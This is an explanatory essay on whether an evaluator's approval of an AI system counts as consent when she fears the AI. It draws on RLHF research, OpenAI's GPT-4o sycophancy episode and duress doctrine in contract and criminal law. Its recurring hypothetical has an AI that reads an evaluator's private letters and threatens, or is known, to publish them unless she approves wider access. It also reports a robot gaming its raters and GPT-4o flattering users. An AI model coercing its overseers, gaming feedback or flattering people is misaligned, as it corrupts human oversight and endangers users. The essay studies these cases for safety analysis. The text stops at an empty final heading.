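# Can approval from evaluators who believe an AI is powerful count as consent?

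## What approval and consent each do

An evaluator of an AI system is a person who rates its output, tests it, or approves it for release. Her approval can range from a high score on one answer to a signature that lets a company offer the system to millions of people. Developers and the public tend to treat such approval both as permission to go ahead and as evidence that the system is aligned, meaning that its aims and conduct fit what the people it serves want and would accept. Either reading makes sense only if the evaluator was free to say no. If she believes that the AI could punish a refusal, or that nobody could stop it whatever she answered, she may approve for reasons that have little to do with her opinion of it. Lawyers and philosophers have long dealt with agreement given out of fear, but almost always between humans, so applying their answers to AI takes some care.

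### Ratings, test verdicts and sign-off

By sheer number, most approvals are ratings. They feed a training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps. People score or compare the AI's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those verdicts. The developer then trains the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In their notation a piece of feedback is

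$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the output on show, $\mathcal{H}$ is a human whose desires fit some reward function, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. The reward model has only the $y_i$ to go on, so it learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand whose raters watched it in flat images. It learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because on screen the raters could not tell the difference.

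Nobody was afraid of the hand, and the paper does not discuss frightened raters. But its formula has no separate term for fear. Noise averages out over many ratings, while frightened raters would all shade their scores the same way. If they only compared two answers from the same system, a uniform upward push would cancel out. But if they were unwilling to mark down particular kinds of answer, such as those in which the system pressed for more access, the reward model would learn that unwillingness as if it were a preference.

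OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who tested the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had reacted well, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. The company later called the launch a mistake and committed to letting doubts like the testers' block a release even when the metrics are good. As far as anyone knows, the users' approval was sincere and given without fear, but it was still poor evidence. Approval from evaluators who fear an AI should be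 discounted further.

Formal sign-off is rarer, and fewer people can give it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to allow deployment. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. External reviewers write public commentary but have no vote. Under the policy, Anthropic seeks reviewers with reasons to be candid, excludes those whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation. These measures guard against pressure from the company. The policy also raises the concern that AI systems might manipulate the evidence used to judge their safety, which is different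 from frightening the people who judge it.

Outside evaluations of AI safety are about to become more common. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Release from a duty

Consent is narrower than approval. It is an act by which one person releases another from a duty owed to her. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Until the friend agrees, the traveller has a duty not to take it. The friend's agreement removes that duty, so taking the car no longer violates the friend's right. Taking it could still be wrong all things considered, for example if the trip is trivial and the friend's family will be stuck at home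 for days.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, calls consent valid when it releases the other party from a duty, and invalid when the duty remains. If the traveller had got the keys by threatening to smash a window, the friend would have said the same words, but the traveller would still have had a duty not to take the car, because threats of that sort invalidate consent. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, points out that criminal lawyers commonly use the word "consent" only for valid consent. They would say that the threatened friend never consented.

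There is also a dispute about what the act of consent consists of. On the mental-state view, the friend consents by inwardly waiving her right, and her words only report that she has done so. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate the waiver, or at least try to. On both views, a frightened evaluator's signature can look the same whether or not she has consented. If she signs without inwardly waiving her objection, she has not consented. If she decides that giving way is the lesser evil and does waive her objection, she has consented, but it is still an open question whether her consent is valid.

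Renzo adds that consent is "full-blooded" only if the recipient is sensitive to what the giver actually has in mind. Otherwise the consent is defective, and the recipient is left with something like a duty to apologise, compensate or explain. On this account, a developer that would have gone ahead whether or not the evaluator meant her signature would have defective consent at best.

### Permission and evidence

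"Endorsement" is a bad word for this subject because it conflates whether approval gives permission with whether it shows that the AI is aligned. A friend who lends her car permits the trip, whether or not she thinks the borrower drives well. A passenger who praises the borrower's driving provides evidence that it is good, but the praise doesn't give the borrower permission to do anything.

Approval and consent are easy to confuse because a free choice usually serves as both. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, a survey of the strains on consent in American law, set out the standard case for relying on free choice. People tend to know their own interests best, so what they agree to is a good guide to what serves them. Choosing for oneself also has value, whatever the choice turns out to serve. The first reason concerns evidence, while the second is much closer to permission.

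Konow (2014), in *Coercion and Consent*, proposes treating consent itself as the inferences that observers draw about people's agreement, which vary in fine degrees. That may suit an economist asking whether a coercive policy is justified, but it fits the borrowed car badly. The traveller either still has a duty to leave the car alone or does not, and a strong inference that the friend would have agreed is not the same as her agreeing. Because evidence does come in degrees, fear could remove the permission and still leave some evidence of alignment. The amount would depend on how much more likely an aligned system was to receive the approval than a misaligned one.

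Which question matters more depends on the evaluator's job. A rater who marks one answer above another is reporting a judgement. She isn't releasing anyone from an obligation, so asking whether her score is "valid consent" is close to a category mistake. It is more useful to ask whether the developer can learn what she thinks from the score. The testers at OpenAI who felt that something was off were also reporting a judgement, while the people who then decided to launch were authorising the release.

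The person who authorises deployment is often deciding about risks to other people. Levinson and Pozen note that the law no longer presumes a consensual deal to be socially valuable when it burdens third parties who did not agree to it. Renzo makes a similar point about morality, that consent can waive only duties owed to the person consenting. An officer who approves deployment can release the developer from a rule against deploying without her signature, but she cannot waive the rights of users and strangers unless they, or some legitimate process, gave her the authority. So her approval is not the public's consent even when she gives it without fear, and calling it "consent" is partly an analogy with the personal case.

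### Kumar's question

In a short July 2024 post, *Consent across power differentials*, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asked how someone with a great deal of control over another person can respect that person's wishes. The difficulty is that the powerful party can influence any measure of those wishes, even by accident. Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. By choosing the setting, the babysitter more or less chooses what the child will say it wants.

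Kumar asks how much of the problem remains when the stronger party cares about the weaker one and is trying to do right, unlike in advertising or colonisation, where the powerful steer the weak for their own ends. Kumar thinks much of it does. Greater intelligence, speed and knowledge all make it easier to predict the other's answer, and it is hard to forget a prediction once it is made. A single agreement at the start would not be enough either, because respect includes room to object later, or to change one's mind about something that nobody foresaw. Kumar offers no settled solution, but suggests shrinking the gap in power as far as possible and deciding things jointly. Kumar also raises the bleaker possibility that wishes may not be solid enough to be the thing one respects.

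A reader of Kumar's post replied that powerful people already face a version of this problem. They find it hard to avoid being surrounded by sycophants even when they sincerely want to, because the sycophants respond by trying not to seem sycophantic. The reader concluded that avoiding large differences in power was the only remedy likely to work in practice. The reply adds to Kumar's post that this can happen without the powerful person manipulating anybody, since weaker people adjust their own answers, even when honestly asked for candour. In AI research, "sycophancy" nearly always means a model flattering people, as GPT-4o did, but here the flatterer would be an evaluator who fears the AI.

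Another reader pointed out that Kumar's list omitted a kind of power, that of a boss who dates an employee. The boss has power over the employee's career, and that power affects their relationship, where it does not belong. Kumar accepted the example. Similarly, an AI's ability to read an evaluator's files has nothing to do with her verdict but could still influence it. Someone else in the discussion proposed that a superintelligence build an accurate model of the weaker person, give the model equal standing and negotiate with it. A reply questioned how accurate the model would have to be. Even a perfect model would only provide excellent evidence of what the person would agree to, because she would not have agreed to anything herself.

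Fear may change what people want as well as what they report. A 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes people who come to hold the preferences their society demands because someone who fakes them might slip up and be punished. The essay suggests that we tend to regard consent based on such preferences as less than fully effective. If that is right, asking an evaluator whether her approval was sincere would not settle whether it counted as consent, since she might truthfully say yes even if fear had shaped what she wanted.

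### One signature, five kinds of fear

A single case makes these distinctions easier to keep apart. A developer has kept an AI inside a closed test environment and now wants to connect it to customers' live systems. The developer asks an evaluator to approve the wider access. She has doubts, but she has learned while testing that the AI can reach her private correspondence, and she fears it will publish the letters if she refuses. That would be an illegitimate penalty, meaning a consequence of refusal that would wrong her. (If the developer responded to a refusal by merely giving the next test to a colleague, she would probably have no complaint.) In every version of the case she signs because of this fear, and only the source of the fear changes.

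- Threat: the AI tells her that it will publish the letters unless she approves.
- Warning: the AI tells her that it may lash out and publish them if she refuses. It is not trying to steer her; the message is meant to spare her a nasty surprise.
- Reputation: the AI has not raised the subject, but colleagues tell her, accurately, that it retaliates against evaluators who refuse.
- Bare power: there is no threat, no warning and no record of retaliation. She knows that it could publish the letters and has nothing to tell her whether it would.
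- False belief: she is convinced that it would retaliate, and she is wrong.

The threat, warning and reputation versions follow cases in Dougherty's 2019 paper, where the penalty for refusing is smashed glasses and the person consents to a pinch. That paper assumes that the person consenting has accurate beliefs about what refusal would bring, so it does not settle the case where those beliefs are false. His 2020 paper takes up mistaken and uncertain fears, and he admits that any answer will look unfair either to the person who agreed out of fear or to a recipient who acted in good faith and did not know about the fear.

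In the evaluator's case, that recipient is usually the developer, which asks for the approval, files it and relies on it, while the evaluator fears the AI. In the consent literature this is third-party duress, meaning duress from someone other than the party who receives the consent. Dougherty holds that it invalidates consent in some cases but not others, depending partly on whether the recipient could have prevented the penalty. The developer doesn't closely resemble the innocent bystander in the philosophers' examples, since it built the AI, stands to profit from the approval, and may well be able to cut off the access that frightens the evaluator. But it can only do that for her sake if it knows she is afraid. A threat might appear in the AI's message logs, but in the bare-power and false-belief versions the AI has sent her nothing, so the developer would have to learn of her fear from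 her.

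## Threats in contract law

Courts have ruled on many signatures like the evaluator's, including some where the party relying on the signature had nothing to do with the threat. An outside auditor works under a contract, but a rating or an internal sign-off usually isn't a contract, so most of these rulings apply to evaluators only by analogy.

### The Restatement's three-part test

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made contract law. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. Section 174 covers physical compulsion, as when one man seizes another's hand and forces it to sign. The victim is then "a mere mechanical instrument" (official comment, quoted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong), and the contract is void, meaning it never existed.

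Under Section 175, a contract is voidable if the victim decided to sign because the other party made an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. The contract stands until the victim chooses to undo it and, as Open Casebook's *Defenses* notes, the victim may prefer to keep it.

Section 176 lists the improper threats. The main list, which Lord Hodge reproduces in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), covers threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as trespass), threats of criminal prosecution, threats to sue in bad faith, and threats that breach a duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. A second list adds some threats that lead to an unfair exchange, including threats to use power for illegitimate ends. Publishing an evaluator's private letters would be a tort in many countries,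 so an AI's explicit threat to do so would probably count as a threat to commit a tort, if a court accepted that a machine can make a threat.

Courts strictly apply the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) collects cases in which judges refused relief because the victim could have sued, borrowed elsewhere or talked to a lawyer first. In *Austin Instrument v Loral*, by contrast, a supplier threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer, who needed them for a government contract, paid more. The New York Court of Appeals found duress because a delay would have put that contract at risk.

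Kiener and Patterson think the requirement is a mistake if it means that refusing must have been unreasonable. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part. Its regular supplier demands five times the usual price, and paying would hurt about as much as missing the deadline. Either choice would be reasonable, but they still call the supplier's conduct coercive. To explain why, they turn to two measures from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. If refusing costs the victim $r$ and complying costs $c$, then

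$$\text{coercive pressure} = r - c, \qquad \text{coercive burden} = r + c.$$

A mugger who demands a wallet at gunpoint puts enormous pressure on the victim, because losing a wallet is far less bad than losing a life. The manufacturer is under much less pressure but carries a heavy burden.

An evaluator's position is closer to the mugging than to the machine part. Signing does her little harm, at least at first, because most of the harm from a bad approval falls on other people. So $c$ is small, and even a fairly mild threat produces a pressure of nearly $r$. But she may well have alternatives. If she could report the threat to someone able to cut off the AI's access to her letters, a court applying the Restatement would ask why she signed instead.

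### Affirming a contract after the threat

Someone who agrees to a contract under threat can lose the right to undo it. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, the English judge Lord Diplock explained that the law treats the victim's consent as revocable unless the victim approves the contract, openly or by implication, once the pressure "has ceased to operate on his mind".

In *Stott v Merit Investment*, an Ontario case, a manager confronted an employee without notice and had him sign a promise to pay off a client's debt to the firm. The employee had no chance to see a lawyer and had good reason to fear for his job. The court would have given him a remedy for economic duress if his later conduct had not affirmed the contract. *Farmers Failed to Show Economic Duress by Lender*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes farmers who accepted the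 benefits of a loan agreement for about two years before they sued. The court found no duress and added that the claim would have failed anyway because the farmers hadn't repudiated the agreement when the pressure ended.

If the AI can still publish a frightened evaluator's letters, the pressure on her hasn't ended, and two years of silence would not count as affirming her approval. A developer that wanted an approval it could rely on would have to remove the AI's access to the letters and then ask her again.

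### The "overborne will"

Courts used to explain duress by claiming that the threat had destroyed the victim's free will, as the US Supreme Court did in *Hartsville Oil Mill v United States* in the early twentieth century. The English contract scholar Patrick Atiyah attacked this idea in his 1982 article "Economic Duress and the 'Overborne Will'". He wrote, in a line Kiener and Patterson quote, that "duress is not inconsistent with act and will". A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has weighed his options and chosen the better one, and the more serious the threat, the more firmly he chooses it. If duress required the absence of will, it would cover only cases where someone else physically moves the victim's hand, which section 174 already covers.

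A softer version of the theory says that threats invalidate consent by causing distress or reluctance, rather than by destroying the will. Kiener and Patterson also reject this version, using a pair of cases from Dougherty. A club owner is threatened with a boycott in one case and false rumours in the other. He would lose $1,000 either way and his state of mind is the same, but only the threat of rumours invalidates his consent. Atiyah thought courts should instead ask which threats people may make, and when a victim who gave in may reopen a matter that seemed settled.

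English judges have largely taken this course, but American courts often keep the old vocabulary. New York still requires a threat that "precluded the exercise of" the victim's free will. The notes to a California jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 332. Affirmative Defense*, describe a victim "bereft of the quality of mind" needed to make a contract.

If Atiyah is right, an evaluator who calmly decides that her letters matter more to her than one bad approval would still be signing under duress. Being terrified of the AI wouldn't be enough on its own to count as duress.

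### One reason among several

People often sign a contract for more than one reason. The leading case on this is the Privy Council's *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), which arose from a fight over Landmark Corporation, an Australian property developer. Alexander Armstrong was the chairman and controlled the largest block of shares, and Alexander Barton was the managing director. In January 1967 Barton signed a deed agreeing to buy out Armstrong's interest. A year later he asked a court to set the deed aside, alleging that Armstrong had threatened to have him murdered.

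The trial judge accepted that Armstrong had made threats, but found that Barton had signed mainly out of commercial necessity. The Court of Appeal of New South Wales ruled that Barton had to show he would not have signed without the threats, which he could not do. The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard Australian appeals, reversed that ruling by three votes to two. The majority applied a rule from fraud law, under which a liar can't uphold a contract by arguing that the victim might have signed anyway. It held that the threats needed only to be "a reason" for signing, and that Armstrong had to prove they had contributed nothing to Barton's decision, which he had failed to do.

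English courts have not fully extended the generous Barton rule to threats against someone's finances. In those cases, the pressure must be "a significant cause" of the agreement, in Lord Goff's phrase. A Singapore court, however, applied the Barton rule to economic pressure in 2008.

Suppose the AI had passed nearly every test the evaluator ran, and she would probably have approved it even if it had never mentioned her letters. Under the Barton rule, her approval would still be tainted. Nobody can rerun the decision without the threat, so the rule puts the burden of proof on the person who made it. That seems fair between Barton and Armstrong, but the rule is much too crude a guide to whether the AI is safe, because an approval she would have given anyway is still evidence about its safety. The burden is also hard to transfer to a developer, since Armstrong bore it because he had made the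 threats himself.

### Hard bargaining

Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agency, sold almost nothing but flights to Pakistan. Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline that flew there directly from the UK. Several agencies, including Times Travel, believed the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end the agency's contract, and it cut the agency's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. The airline was entitled to do both. It then offered a new contract on condition that Times Travel give up its claims to the unpaid commission, and refused to let a director take a draft away for legal advice. Without tickets the agency would have gone out of business, so it signed.

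By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the pressure had made the agency sign or that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The only issue was whether the pressure was illegitimate even though everything the airline had threatened was lawful. All five judges ruled for the airline.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the justices, found that English courts had accepted lawful threats as duress in two kinds of case. In the first, someone exploits knowledge of a crime. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the bank's representatives implied to the father that, unless he took on the debt, his son could be transported for life. In the second, a party uses disreputable means to put someone in a weak position, then forces them to drop a legal claim. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former chairman of a collapsed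 company withheld information from its liquidators and used forgery and false evidence to block their fundraising. He relented only when they agreed not to pursue him.

The airline had used its monopoly ruthlessly, but it had done nothing of that sort. English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power and no general duty to negotiate in good faith, and Lord Hodge thought creating them was a matter for Parliament. Lord Burrows agreed about the result but applied a different test, under which a lawful threat is illegitimate if the threatening party has deliberately made the victim more vulnerable and does not honestly believe in its own position. The airline's threat was legitimate under that test because the trial judge had accepted that it genuinely believed it did not owe the main commission. Lord Hodge would have let the airline win even if it had acted in bad faith.

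American courts are also wary of punishing people for using their contractual rights. The Commercial Division Blog (2026) reports a ruling that banks did not commit economic duress when they threatened to stop lending and foreclose after a borrower defaulted, because the loan agreement allowed both. Outside commerce, the Privy Council (2003) rejected a duress claim by a soldier in the SAS, a British special forces regiment, whose superiors had told him to sign an agreement or return to his ordinary unit.

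None of this would help an AI that threatened to publish letters, even if publishing them were lawful. Lord Burrows gives a threat to reveal true information to a newspaper unless the victim pays as a classic example of blackmail. Lord Hodge quotes an Australian textbook's view that courts may more readily condemn threats to publish information than commercial threats, because threats to publish have no commercial purpose.

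The developer's own pressure is harder to challenge. Suppose it tells a freelance evaluator, truthfully, that it will stop hiring her if she keeps failing its systems. Under English law it may refuse to enter a new contract for any reason or none, and after *Times Travel* she would have little chance of proving duress. But anyone who wants to know whether the system is safe should still distrust her next approval, because lawful pressure can make an approval as unreliable as an unlawful threat can.

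### Hardship that the buyer did not cause

Paul and Alice Leffmann were German Jews who fled to Italy in 1937 after losing their business and home to Nazi persecution. The next year, as Italy also became dangerous, they sold Picasso's painting *The Actor* to Paris dealers for $12,000 to pay for their escape. Only days earlier, they had told another dealer that they had rejected that price. The Metropolitan Museum of Art has had the painting since 1952. The Leffmanns' great-grandniece, Laurel Zuckerman, sued unsuccessfully to recover it.

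In *Zuckerman v. Metro. Museum of Art* (2018), the US District Court accepted all of this as true for the sake of argument, but still held that the sale was not made under duress because neither the dealers nor the museum had made a wrongful threat. The Leffmanns had turned down offers, bargained for a better price and kept the proceeds. The court thought Italian law would lead to the same result, since it required "a specific and concrete threat of harm" intended to extract the agreement, and general persecution did not count.

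Kiener and Patterson defend the principle with an argument from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. People with cancer want to be able to give valid consent to chemotherapy, and a rule that hardship alone cancels consent would take that power away from the people who need it most. Similarly, if refugees in the Leffmanns' position could later undo a sale, a dealer might offer them even less, or nothing. This is a good argument for letting desperate people make binding sales, but a weaker one for letting a museum keep a bargain that depended on the seller's desperation, decades after the bargain stopped being any use to her.

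An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2019 on a different ground, that the family had waited too long, according to the New York Courts. Congress has since removed that obstacle for claims to Nazi-looted art. The White House's *Congressional Bills S. 1884 and S. 3971 Signed into Law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the president signed an act that extends and expands an earlier law on such claims. Snell & Wilmer's *The Revised HEAR Act* quotes a passage naming the Zuckerman appeal as one of the rulings that had frustrated the earlier law's purpose. But the act targets defences based on the passage of time. Withers' *A new era for Nazi-era art claims* points out that the claim might well have failed anyway, because the trial court had dismissed it for lack of duress.

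On this approach, an evaluator who knows only that an AI could hurt her has a weak case, because nobody has made a specific threat to obtain her approval. Her case would be stronger if the AI had a record of punishing refusals and had hinted at it. Courts do recognise implied threats, as in *Williams v Bayley*, where the bank's representatives never said outright that they would prosecute the son.

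### Duress as a loss of standing

Kiener and Patterson argue that all these cases depend on how the party who wants to enforce the contract behaved. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, they say that claiming a right under a contract means telling someone "you owe this to me", which requires a kind of authority over her. A person earns that authority by treating her, while seeking her agreement, as someone capable of deciding for herself. A person who threatens her has not done so and becomes, in a phrase they borrow from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, unfit to acquire the right.

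On this view the victim did agree, but the threatener can't rely on her agreement, much as a police officer can't rely on a confession obtained by torture. She can raise this objection and undo the contract, or waive the objection and restore his standing to rely on her agreement, which is how Kiener and Patterson explain affirmation. She loses this choice if she had adequate legal remedies at the time and didn't use them.

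How much pressure the law allows depends on the relationship. Companies may bargain hard with each other and are expected to sue when mistreated. A trustee may not put even mild pressure on a beneficiary for the trustee's own gain. Employers fall in between. They may make job-related demands, but they may not use the threat of dismissal to extract unrelated concessions.

The account explains how someone can be under duress while thinking clearly, and why only the victim can decide to undo the contract. It also makes sense of blackmail, where a person may be entitled to report a crime but have no standing to enforce a contract he obtained by threatening to report it.

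But this leaves the difficulty largely unsolved, because courts that treat lawful pressure as improper when it breaks the norms of the relationship must still work out what those norms are. Kiener and Patterson's own examples show how hard that is. They condemn the supplier who charges five times the usual price for the urgent machine part. Yet when they discuss *Austin Instrument*, they accept that a supplier may demand a higher price when a contract is first made, and that the wrong lies in doing so once the buyer is locked in. They don't mention any earlier promise to deliver in the machine-part example, and under *Times Travel*, a monopolist that has made no such promise may charge what it likes.

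The emphasis on relationships is probably the most useful part of this account for AI evaluators. It implies that a person paid by the hour to rate answers could more easily disown what she approved than a large auditing firm could, because the firm has lawyers it could be expected to use and she does not. An employer who threatened to dismiss an evaluator for an honest refusal could not really defend the threat as related to her job, because her job is to give honest verdicts.

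### Threats from someone else

An opinion piece in The Art Newspaper (2018) complained that the Zuckerman claim had failed because the duress came from the Nazi government and not from the dealers or the museum. Under the Restatement, that fact alone would not defeat a claim. Section 175(2) lets a victim of threats by someone outside the transaction undo the contract unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal.

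Zuckerman would still have had trouble, because the persecution was not a threat aimed at making the Leffmanns sell a painting. But the dealers might have found it hard to claim ignorance. According to the complaint, the son of the dealer who negotiated the purchase told a prospective buyer that the painting had come from "an Italian collector".

This rule is awkward for Kiener and Patterson. If duress depends on the recipient's misconduct, a recipient who has done nothing wrong should keep its standing. Yet under section 175(2) it can lose the contract if it has not yet given value or relied on it. They could reply that a recipient who knowingly exploits someone else's threat has also broken the norms, but this does not explain why an innocent recipient can lose the contract. The simpler explanation is that the rule divides a loss between two parties who did not make the threat, and favours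 the victim until the other party has something at stake.

In the evaluator's case, the outsider is the AI. (If a court treated the AI as the developer's agent, the threat might count as the developer's own, and the developer would lose the protection.) The developer can easily show that it gave value by paying the evaluator and that it relied materially on her approval by releasing the system. Its protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether it had reason to know of the threat.

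Under that standard, a party can have reason to know of a threat it never noticed. A developer whose logs of the AI's messages contain the threat would struggle to plead ignorance on the ground that nobody read them. So would a developer whose staff all know that the AI retaliates against evaluators. The developer has a better case if the threat reached the evaluator through a channel the developer could not have monitored and she told nobody.

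Even then, the protection would settle matters only between the developer and the evaluator. Suppose the developer releases the system on Monday, in good faith, and learns about the threat on Tuesday. By analogy with section 175(2), the evaluator could not make Monday's release a breach of the developer's duty to her by withdrawing her approval. But the developer would know that she had signed out of fear, and users would still be relying on a system that nobody had freely judged safe.

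## Fear and belief in criminal law

Criminal courts deal with fear in two situations. A person may ask to be excused for a crime she committed because of a threat, or a court may have to decide whether a person who gave in to a threat consented. An evaluator who passes a dangerous system to protect her letters is in both positions, because she may have exposed the system's users to harm and a developer wants to rely on an approval she gave out of fear. Courts require much more to excuse a crime than to find that there was no consent.

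### Crimes committed under threat

The leading English case on the excuse is the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005). Hasan admitted forcing his way into a house with a knife to steal from a safe. He said that a man with a reputation for violence had threatened to harm him and his family unless he did it, and had sent an armed companion to make sure. The jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it. Lord Bingham set out the limits of the defence:

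- The threat must be one of death or serious injury.
- Its target must be the defendant, his immediate family or someone else close to him.
- The defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine, and his response must be one that a reasonable person might have shared.
- The threat must have directly caused the crime.
- The defendant must have had no reasonable way out, such as going to the police.
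- He must not have exposed himself to the threat voluntarily.

Duress is no defence to murder or attempted murder, even for a defendant who meets all these conditions. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords denied the defence to accomplices in murder as well as to killers.

Much of the argument in *Hasan* was about voluntary exposure to threats. According to *R v Hasan* (2005), a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, a defendant who chooses to associate with criminals loses the defence of duress if he ought reasonably to have foreseen a risk of compulsion by threats of violence. An evaluator who takes a lawful job testing AI systems is not in that position.

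The trial judge had asked the jury whether Hasan "rightly or wrongly" believed in the threats. Lord Bingham thought this too generous, because it left out whether the belief was reasonable. LCCSA also summarises an appeal by a group of hijackers whose trial judge had required evidence of an actual threat. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong, and that a reasonable belief in a threat could be enough. So an evaluator who sincerely but mistakenly thinks an AI will attack her could have an excuse, but only if she has good grounds for thinking so.

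Lord Bingham also criticised a 1971 decision, *R v Hudson and Taylor*, which is closer to the evaluator's situation than any burglary. Two young women had lied in court after a group of men threatened to hurt them if they told the truth. One of the men sat in the public gallery while they testified. The Court of Appeal quashed their perjury convictions. Lord Bingham sympathised with the women but could not accept that a witness in a Manchester courtroom had no way to avoid giving in to a threat that nobody could carry out there and then. He thought the defendant must reasonably expect the retaliation to follow immediately or almost immediately.

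American law is somewhat more lenient. The American Law Institute wrote the Model Penal Code (1962) as a template for state legislatures. Its section on duress, 2.09, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, excuses a defendant if someone used or threatened unlawful force against him or another person and "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" would have been unable to resist. vLex's treatise chapter *§ 23.08. Model Penal Code* notes that the force need not be deadly and the harm need not be imminent. Section 2.09 has no exception for murder, but it denies the defence to anyone who recklessly got into a situation where duress was probable.

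The Code's drafters justified the reasonable-firmness test by saying that the law would be hypocritical if it held people to a standard that judges could not say they should and could meet themselves. The official commentary on Hawaii's version, published by the Hawaii State Legislature, gives a similar reason and adds that the defendant's conduct is still "voluntary" because it results from a conscious decision. The excuse depends on what people can fairly be blamed for, so a court can grant it even when it accepts that the defendant knew exactly what she was doing.

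By these standards an evaluator who gave in to protect her letters has no excuse. Publishing them would hurt her badly, but it isn't death, injury or force of any kind. (Passing a dangerous system is often no crime at all, so in practice the question would usually be whether her employer or her profession should blame her, and they may be more lenient than a court.)

### The burden of proof

Keshia Dixon, the defendant in the US Supreme Court case *Dixon v. United States* (2006), bought guns at two gun shows while under indictment, giving a false address and denying the indictment. She admitted knowing that this was a crime, but her defence was that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she didn't buy the guns for him. The trial judge told the jury that she had to prove duress by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. She argued that the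 government should have to disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt.

The Supreme Court ruled against her by seven votes to two. The government had to prove that she knew her statements were false and that she knew she was breaking the law, and she had admitted knowing both. Even if the threats had overborne her will, she still had that knowledge. Duress could excuse the crime without disproving any element of it. Since Congress had not said who must prove duress, the Court presumed that it wanted the common-law rule, which put the burden on the defendant.

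Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have left the burden of persuading the jury with the prosecution, where it normally lies in criminal cases. The Model Penal Code and English law also place it on the prosecution. In *Hasan*, the judge told the jurors to convict only if they were sure that the defence failed on at least one of his questions.

Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the majority, gave a practical reason for its rule. The defendant knows what happened, but the person who made the threat is often unwilling to testify, so the prosecution may be unable to disprove the defendant's account. That reason would carry less weight against an evaluator if the developer's logs recorded the AI's threat.

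### Submission and consent

Criminal courts have worked out how fear affects consent most fully in sexual offence cases. In *R v Olugboja* (1981), heard by the England and Wales Court of Appeal, the defendant had made no explicit threat of violence. The complainant, who was sixteen, had not resisted, but she said that she had been frightened. Another man had raped her earlier the same evening, and the defendant knew what she had said about it. His lawyer argued that only violence or the threat of it could cancel consent, and compared this with the duress defence. If the law excuses a crime only when the threat is of death or violence, the lawyer argued, it should be equally strict about when a person may say that she did not really consent.

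The court rejected the argument and upheld the conviction. Parliament had defined rape in 1976 as intercourse without consent, with no mention of force, fear or fraud, so the prosecution did not have to prove any of them. The court said that a person can submit without consenting, and that jurors should look at the complainant's state of mind immediately before the act, the events leading up to it and how they had affected her.

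The defence had warned that this would turn some kinds of blackmail into rape, and gave the example of a man who threatens to reveal a woman's past to her fiancé. The judges did not say how to decide such a case. They said that jurors would need fuller guidance, because consent covers states of mind ranging from desire to reluctant acquiescence, and the line between acquiescence and mere submission may be hard to draw. People could fairly complain that this is too vague to tell them in advance what the law allows. But under this approach a threat of exposure might defeat consent, even though it could never excuse someone who committed a burglary because of it.

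England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 gave juries more guidance. Under section 74, a person consents if she agrees by choice and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Section 75 creates a presumption against consent if the prosecution proves that the defendant did the act, that one of the listed circumstances existed, and that he knew it existed. The list includes unlawful detention, violence against the complainant, and her fear of immediate violence against herself or someone else, if any person caused that fear at the time or immediately beforehand.

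Once the prosecution has proved all this, the law presumes that the complainant did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe she did. The presumption is fairly weak, because it no longer applies if there is enough evidence to make consent a real issue. The prosecution then has to prove the absence of consent in the ordinary way. Consent can also be invalid in circumstances that are not on the list. A threat to publish the complainant's letters is not listed, for example, but a jury could still decide under section 74 that it left her without the freedom to choose.

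Because section 75 refers to fear caused by "any person", the threat can come from someone other than the defendant. If the same rule governed AI evaluations, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had made the threat. But the presumption would apply only if the developer actually knew about the threat, which is harder to prove than the "reason to know" that matters in American contract law. Unlike in *Dixon*, where the frightened person had to prove her fear, a developer that knew about the threat would have to point to some evidence that the evaluator had approved freely.

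### Whether the victim's fear must be reasonable

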